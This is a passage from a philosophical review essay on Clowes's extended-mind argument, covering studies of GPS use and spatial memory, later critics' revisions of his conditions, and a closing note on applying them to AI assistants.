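| Wayfinding | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) | Six found GPS users better, two worse, one no different |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) | None; the studies correlated GPS use with self-ratings |

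These effects are small. A correlation of −0.18 means that GPS use accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in what people know about a place. Miola and colleagues also judged that 16 of the 23 studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. All but one of the experiments tested people while they were using a GPS, so the wayfinding result is weak evidence of how well they would find their way without one.

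The consistently negative results for knowledge of the environment come from studies that measured people's existing habits, or how long they looked at a map on the screen. It is hard to tell from such studies whether GPS weakens spatial memory or people with weak spatial memory use GPS more. When researchers assigned the navigation method themselves, the results depended partly on what GPS was compared with. In one of the two experiments that favoured GPS, the other group had to ask people for directions. The comparison closest to Clowes's own is with a paper map, and those results differ too. Miola and colleagues report one experiment in which GPS users learned the overall layout less well than map users, and another that found no difference in how accurately the two groups judged directions.

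In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tried to establish whether GPS use weakens spatial memory or people with weaker spatial memory use GPS more. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, on two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one maze, participants learned which of two neighbouring paths held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that participants could still find the object if they had learned where its path lay among the landmarks, but not if they had only memorised "turn left here". Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first of these trials, and in the other maze they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations were weak, between about −0.20 and −0.26.

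About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more since the first tests showed a steeper decline on some of them. The correlation was −0.68 on the second re-paired trial (95% interval −0.91 to −0.10), but there was no such relationship on the first. Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS use probably caused the decline, since heavy users had not rated their sense of direction as poor and so were probably not compensating for it. But these self-ratings were a doubtful measure of ability. People who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster, did worse on its re-paired trials and performed no differently in the second maze. With so few people at the follow-up, the finding mainly justifies a larger study.

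A more controlled test found no harm to navigation. In *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) gave 17 people smart glasses with GPS to use for three months, while 16 others navigated on foot without it. They found no difference between the groups in how their ability to find their way around a virtual city without a map changed over that time. Brain scans suggested that, among the GPS users, activity in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, had become slightly less coordinated with activity in some other regions. But the researchers called that analysis exploratory because they had tested about 60 connections on each side of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. They also assigned people to groups by their willingness to wear the glasses, and the users averaged only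 33 hours of GPS navigation, which is too little to rule out an effect of using it for years.

Other recent findings are just as mixed. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance*, found no link between relying on GPS and navigating badly. Hilton and Fabrikant (2026), who studied 45 people walking two unfamiliar routes on three days, describe earlier research on habitual GPS use as inconsistent.

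The Lisbon story contains a modest claim, that people can learn a city while a device is guiding them, and a stronger one, that using the device has no downside for the driver. The evidence is compatible with the modest claim. In a virtual-reality experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2023), people using a map aid knew more about both the landmarks and the overall layout with each of four visits. An anecdote can't support the stronger claim, because Clowes doesn't know how well he would have learned Lisbon from a paper map over the same weeks, and some of the experiments suggest that he would have learned it better. It seems most likely that people learn a place more slowly or less thoroughly with satellite navigation, to a degree that depends on how they use it. It is still unclear whether using it also weakens their general ability to navigate.

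Better studies could answer that question without settling whether the device is part of the driver's mind. Clowes acknowledged in 2013 that evidence of heavy reliance will not persuade theorists such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who think that only brain states have meaning in their own right and that marks in a notebook mean something only because people interpret them. Scaffolding theorists and extended mind theorists could also each explain either result. If drivers did much worse without their phones, a scaffolding theorist would say that they had lost an ability, and an extended mind theorist could say that the experimenters had removed part of the system they were testing. If the drivers did just as well, the scaffolding theorist could say that the phone had only ever been an aid, and the extended mind theorist could say that the drivers had two ways of doing the same job.

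## How other philosophers took up the paper and how Clowes developed it

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 64 works citing *Thinking in the Cloud* in April 2026. Some mention it only in passing. For instance, *The Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (Smart, Heersmink and Clowes, 2017) cites it as one of several studies of the internet and human thinking, and again as a reference on cloud computing and personalisation. Direct criticism of epistemic possession seems to be rare. The discussions most relevant to Clowes's argument come from philosophers who approached the same question with different criteria, and from Clowes himself, who kept revising his answer.

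### Smart's revisions of the original conditions

In his 2017 review, Smart names Clowes's conditions among several sets that philosophers could examine in future, and then works with Clark's shorter list. His suggestions are still relevant to Clowes's conditions, because Clowes kept constancy, facility and trust from that list.

Smart thought a separate availability condition might be unnecessary, since a device matters only as a way to reach online information and the accessibility condition already requires that people can get that information when they need it. Clowes's constancy condition is harder to drop because it also requires that the user habitually consult the information before acting, a habit a person can keep while changing devices.

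Clark had excluded Google because people evaluate what they find there. Smart replied that only research on actual users could show whether they do. In *Minds Online*, Smart, Clowes and Heersmink (2017) cite studies suggesting that web users seldom check what they read, and that they judge its credibility by features such as a site's design. If so, many people meet the trust condition when they use the web, which supports Clowes's complaint that the condition is too easy to meet.

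Smart also raised a problem about distance. If Otto kept his notes in the cloud, they might be in a database on the other side of the planet, and it seems odd to say that his mind extends that far. One could require every external part of a mind to be in direct contact with the person's body, but this would rule out nearly all extension through the internet. Smart adapted one of Daniel Dennett's thought experiments to show that distance alone may not matter. In it, surgeons move someone's hippocampus to a jar in another country and connect it to the rest of the brain over the internet. If the hippocampus keeps working as before, it still seems to be part of that person's mind.

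Epistemic possession is a more plausible limit than distance. Deacon Jones can search and correct his notes wherever Evernote stores them, but he has no such control over a stranger's web page, even if the server is next door.

### Degrees of integration

Heersmink and Sutton (2018), in *Cognition and the Web*, doubt that it is useful to ask whether a tool is part of a mind. They point out that trust, accessibility and other such conditions are matters of degree, which makes them poor conditions, and propose eight dimensions instead. A person and a resource that score high on most of these dimensions are a good candidate for an extended cognitive system, while low scores on most suggest scaffolding. They cite Clowes only at this point, in a brief "compare" reference.

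They tried the dimensions on Wikipedia, the film database IMDB and Google Search, taking a college student as the typical user.

| Dimension | What it measures | Wikipedia | IMDB | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information goes only to the user, or back and forth | One-way | One-way or two-way | Two-way |
| Accessibility | How reliably the user can get the information | High | High | High |
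| Durability | How regular and lasting the use is | Low to high | Medium | High |
| Trust | How far the user takes the information to be true | Medium to high | High | High |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention the tool needs in use | High | High | High |
| Informational transparency | How easily the user understands the information | High | High | Low to medium |
| Individualisation | How far the tool is fitted to one person | None | Medium | High |
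| Transformation | How far use has changed the person's thinking | Low to medium | Low to medium | High |
| **Overall integration** | | **Low to medium** | **Medium** | **Medium to high** |

These ratings are Heersmink and Sutton's judgements, supported by surveys and experiments where possible. Wikipedia's range for durability, for example, reflects a survey in which 52 per cent of students used it frequently and 22 per cent rarely or never. Google's high score for trust draws on an eye-tracking study in which students preferred links near the top of the page even when the summaries were less relevant to their task. Heersmink and Sutton describe the exercise as an idealisation.

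They agree with Clowes that most web use is scaffolding. Their main reason is that information mostly travels one way, from the web to the reader. In the cases they regard as deeply integrated, such as a long calculation on paper, each thing the person writes down affects the next step.

For similar reasons, they reject the suggestion by Sparrow and colleagues that people use the internet as a transactive memory partner, as couples do when they rely on each other to remember different things. In one recorded conversation, a husband and wife tried to name a show they had seen on their honeymoon over 40 years earlier. She remembered that John Hanson was in it, which prompted him to say "Desert Song", and she recognised the title. Google also offers prompts, but these come from search statistics rather than a shared past, and Google does not rely on the user to remember anything. This helps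 explain why Clowes could allow that a spouse's memory might be part of an extended mind while excluding anonymous web pages.

Heersmink and Sutton favour the same kind of positive case as Clowes. They think the strongest candidates are appointments, notes, photographs and to-do lists that people store online for themselves. People are likely to trust this material and understand it easily because they created it.

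Heersmink and Sutton rate Google Search highest overall of the three services, whereas Clowes uses it as his standard example of a system too closed to its user to count. They mark Google down for its hidden algorithms, but on only one of its eight scores. For Clowes, a serious failure of penetrability is enough to exclude a resource, however much a person uses it. Heersmink and Sutton also value individualisation only for making a tool easier to use, so they give Google full credit for profiling its users automatically. Clowes valued it partly because it showed a person actively making a resource their own.

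The disagreement is milder than it looks from the ratings, since Heersmink and Sutton do not say that Google Search is part of anyone's mind, and Clowes says only that such systems "might be best" regarded as scaffolds. Their approach also avoids the need for a threshold for penetrability, which Clowes could not supply. But an overall rating depends on how one weighs the dimensions, which Heersmink and Sutton say varies with what one is trying to explain. Google Search should rank high if one wants to explain how much a service shapes someone's thinking. It is less clear that it belongs to that person's mind, because daily use and convenience may not make up for the user's inability to find out why a result appeared.

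Heersmink and Sutton also discuss David Ludwig's argument challenging the condition of prior endorsement. Laura corrects one fact in a Wikipedia article, leaves another alone, and later forgets which was which. When she looks them up again, both facts play the same part in her thinking, although she endorsed only one of them. Ludwig concludes that past endorsement cannot matter to a theory about what guides behaviour now. This objection largely does not apply to epistemic possession, because epistemic possession concerns what Laura can do now. If the article's edit history shows her which fact she changed, she can still investigate both.

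### Unnoticed in use, but open to scrutiny

Two requirements in Clowes's account seem to conflict. A tool is ready for deep incorporation when its user stops noticing it, but it also has to be open to the user's scrutiny. Clowes raised this problem himself and answered that the user must be able to examine the tool when needed, not while using it. Gordon Bell, for example, could wear his camera all day without thinking about it and still investigate how his software had labelled a picture.

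Clark (2015) describes a closely related dilemma about knowledge in *What 'Extended Me' knows*. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they reached it through a cognitive skill of their own. Checking a source is such a skill, but it requires the person to treat the source as an object to assess, and a tool looks less like such an object the more it looks like part of the person's mind.

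Clark's solution is that the brain can do some of the checking without the person's attention. He bases this on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will encounter. In a passage that Smart quotes, Clark says that the entries in Otto's notebook go through the same automatic checks as his biological memories. This also answers Kourken Michaelian's worry that the trust condition requires people to accept a notebook less critically than they accept their own memories.

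Automatic checks are probably good at catching surprises. If an entry placed the Museum of Modern Art in Chicago, Otto might well feel that something was wrong. Such checks would be much less useful against Clowes's imaginary lunch implant, whose hidden advertisements are as plausible as its genuine suggestions. A user with access to the implant's records could discover the advertisements, but would first need a reason to look. Users therefore seem to need both Clark's checks and Clowes's scrutiny.

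Some evidence suggests that people's sense of what they know is a poor guide to when they should check information. In *Minds Online*, Smart and colleagues describe experiments in which searching the web made people more confident of their own knowledge, even when they could no longer access the web, though another study found that access made people feel they knew less. Clowes suggests that the confident users may be recognising what they can now reliably find out. This reasonably defends their confidence that they can find an answer, but it doesn't help them judge whether the answer is good.

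Ease of use may make matters worse, because people tend to judge information as truer when they find it easier to process. *Minds Online* calls this the "extended cognizer vs. extended knower problem", in which the features that make a resource a good candidate for part of the mind can also make its user worse at gaining knowledge from it. Simpler displays could add to the problem. A spoken answer, for example, is easier to use than a web page but leaves out the surrounding details that help readers judge a source.

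Record and Miller, who would drop the trust condition, take the same conflict further. They doubt that the original criteria can be repaired and call for reassessing the whole extended mind thesis. In *Minds Online*, Smart and colleagues question how much checking responsible people need to do. Drivers can reasonably trust road signs without checking them because so many people rely on the signs that somebody will soon notice and correct a serious mistake. Some websites may be reliable for the same reason. This weakens the case for constant suspicion, but it does not make the signs part of a driver's mind, just as Sterelny's Tube map is not part of a passenger's mind.

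In *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, Smart and Clowes (2021) reply to Lukas Schwengerer, who wanted internet users to exercise virtues such as open-mindedness and intellectual autonomy, and thought that a dimensional account of the extended mind could accommodate this. Smart and Clowes answer that these virtues conflict with several of the dimensions, not just trust. As another solution, they suggest that careful scrutiny matters most while a person is learning to use a system. By checking its answers, the person learns when it is trustworthy, and can later accept some answers automatically and still be justified.

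This is more realistic than expecting people to investigate every answer, but it works only if the system stays much the same. Smart and Clowes discuss a case that shows the difficulty. The philosopher Michael Lynch had reported that Google answered "What happened to the dinosaurs?" with a creationist passage, an example that Heersmink and Sutton repeat as a warning. When Smart and Clowes tried the question in October 2020, they got an answer about a mass extinction 65.5 million years ago, and a similar one on a newly installed virtual machine with no search history. They also asked Google ten history questions and found all its answers correct, but acknowledged that the test was too small to support a general conclusion.

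Google's newer dinosaur answer is better, but a user who had judged Google by its earlier answer would have been relying on outdated experience. Smart and Clowes accept that variable reliability would be a reason for caution.

### From parts of a mind to parts of a person

Clowes's later work puts more weight on people's capacity to direct their own lives. *Immaterial Engagement* (Clowes, 2018) considers how human agency fits into a culture of internet-enabled objects, with planning and reflection among its main themes. *The Internet Extended Person* (Clowes, 2020) separates the question of whether a system is part of someone's mind from the question of whether it helps make them the person they are. Clowes starts from John Locke's idea of a person as a thinking being that can recognise itself as the same at different times and places.

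Clowes uses the word "exoself", from a novel by Greg Egan, for an external system that really is part of a person. A "doppelganger" only appears to be an exoself, and undermines the person's coherence or agency. That term had already been applied to fitness trackers that people come to find oppressive, among other examples. Clowes identifies three ways an online system might extend someone: by supporting the story they tell about their life, giving them skills that help define who they are, or helping them regulate their behaviour.

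Clowes argues that Heersmink and Sutton's dimensions are not enough to determine which systems extend a person, because these three functions call for different kinds of integration. A photo archive might support someone's life story even if they opened it only a few times a year, but a system for controlling a habit would presumably need more regular use. Clowes says the crucial requirement is that people can still review, plan and examine their mental lives. A technology that allows this has what he calls "reflective transparency", which is recognisably a successor to cognitive penetrability.

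The new version deals with a weakness in the 2014 paper, where Clowes treated Google's profiling of him and his own arrangement of his phone as the same kind of personalisation. He now distinguishes systems that companies tailor to us from those we customise ourselves, and lists tailoring by companies among the features that tend to produce doppelgangers.

The other weakness was that much of the brain is opaque to reflection and yet part of the mind. It is more natural to require openness to reflection of whatever makes someone a particular person, since the visual system can be part of a mind without doing that. But by distinguishing the person from the mind, Clowes now allows that a system might be part of someone's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense without being part of the person, so opacity may no longer be enough to exclude a search engine from the mind.

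He also became less inclined to leave the problem to individual users. In 2014 he expected many people to prefer tools they could inspect and control, and thought designers might make penetrability a goal. In 2021, he and Smart asked whether it was fair to make individuals responsible for their own safety from bad information, and pointed to the duties of governments and technology companies. This fits with epistemic possession, because most people can't discover why a service has shown them something unless its provider makes the explanation available.

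### Applications to AI assistants

Little published work seems to apply Clowes's conditions to the current generation of AI assistants. The closest precedent is an informal comparison in *Minds Online*, where Smart and colleagues rated resources from 0 to 1 by averaging their scores on Heersmink's dimensions. A printed encyclopaedia scored 0.36 and Wikipedia in a web browser 0.48. Conversational agents such as Apple's Siri scored 0.64, the same as a tool for browsing a structured database of Wikipedia's contents.

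The comparison left out penetrability, which Clowes would most want to know about. *Minds Online* itself notes that penetrability appears in neither the original conditions nor Heersmink's dimensions, and questions whether hidden commercial algorithms can be irrelevant to what belongs to a person. It suggests that services driven by such algorithms may be closer to a collective memory than to an individual's own. An assistant could therefore rate highly by being quick, familiar and closely fitted to its user, and still fail Clowes's sixth condition. An assistant that answered from the user's own notes, and showed which note each answer came from, would have a better chance of meeting it.
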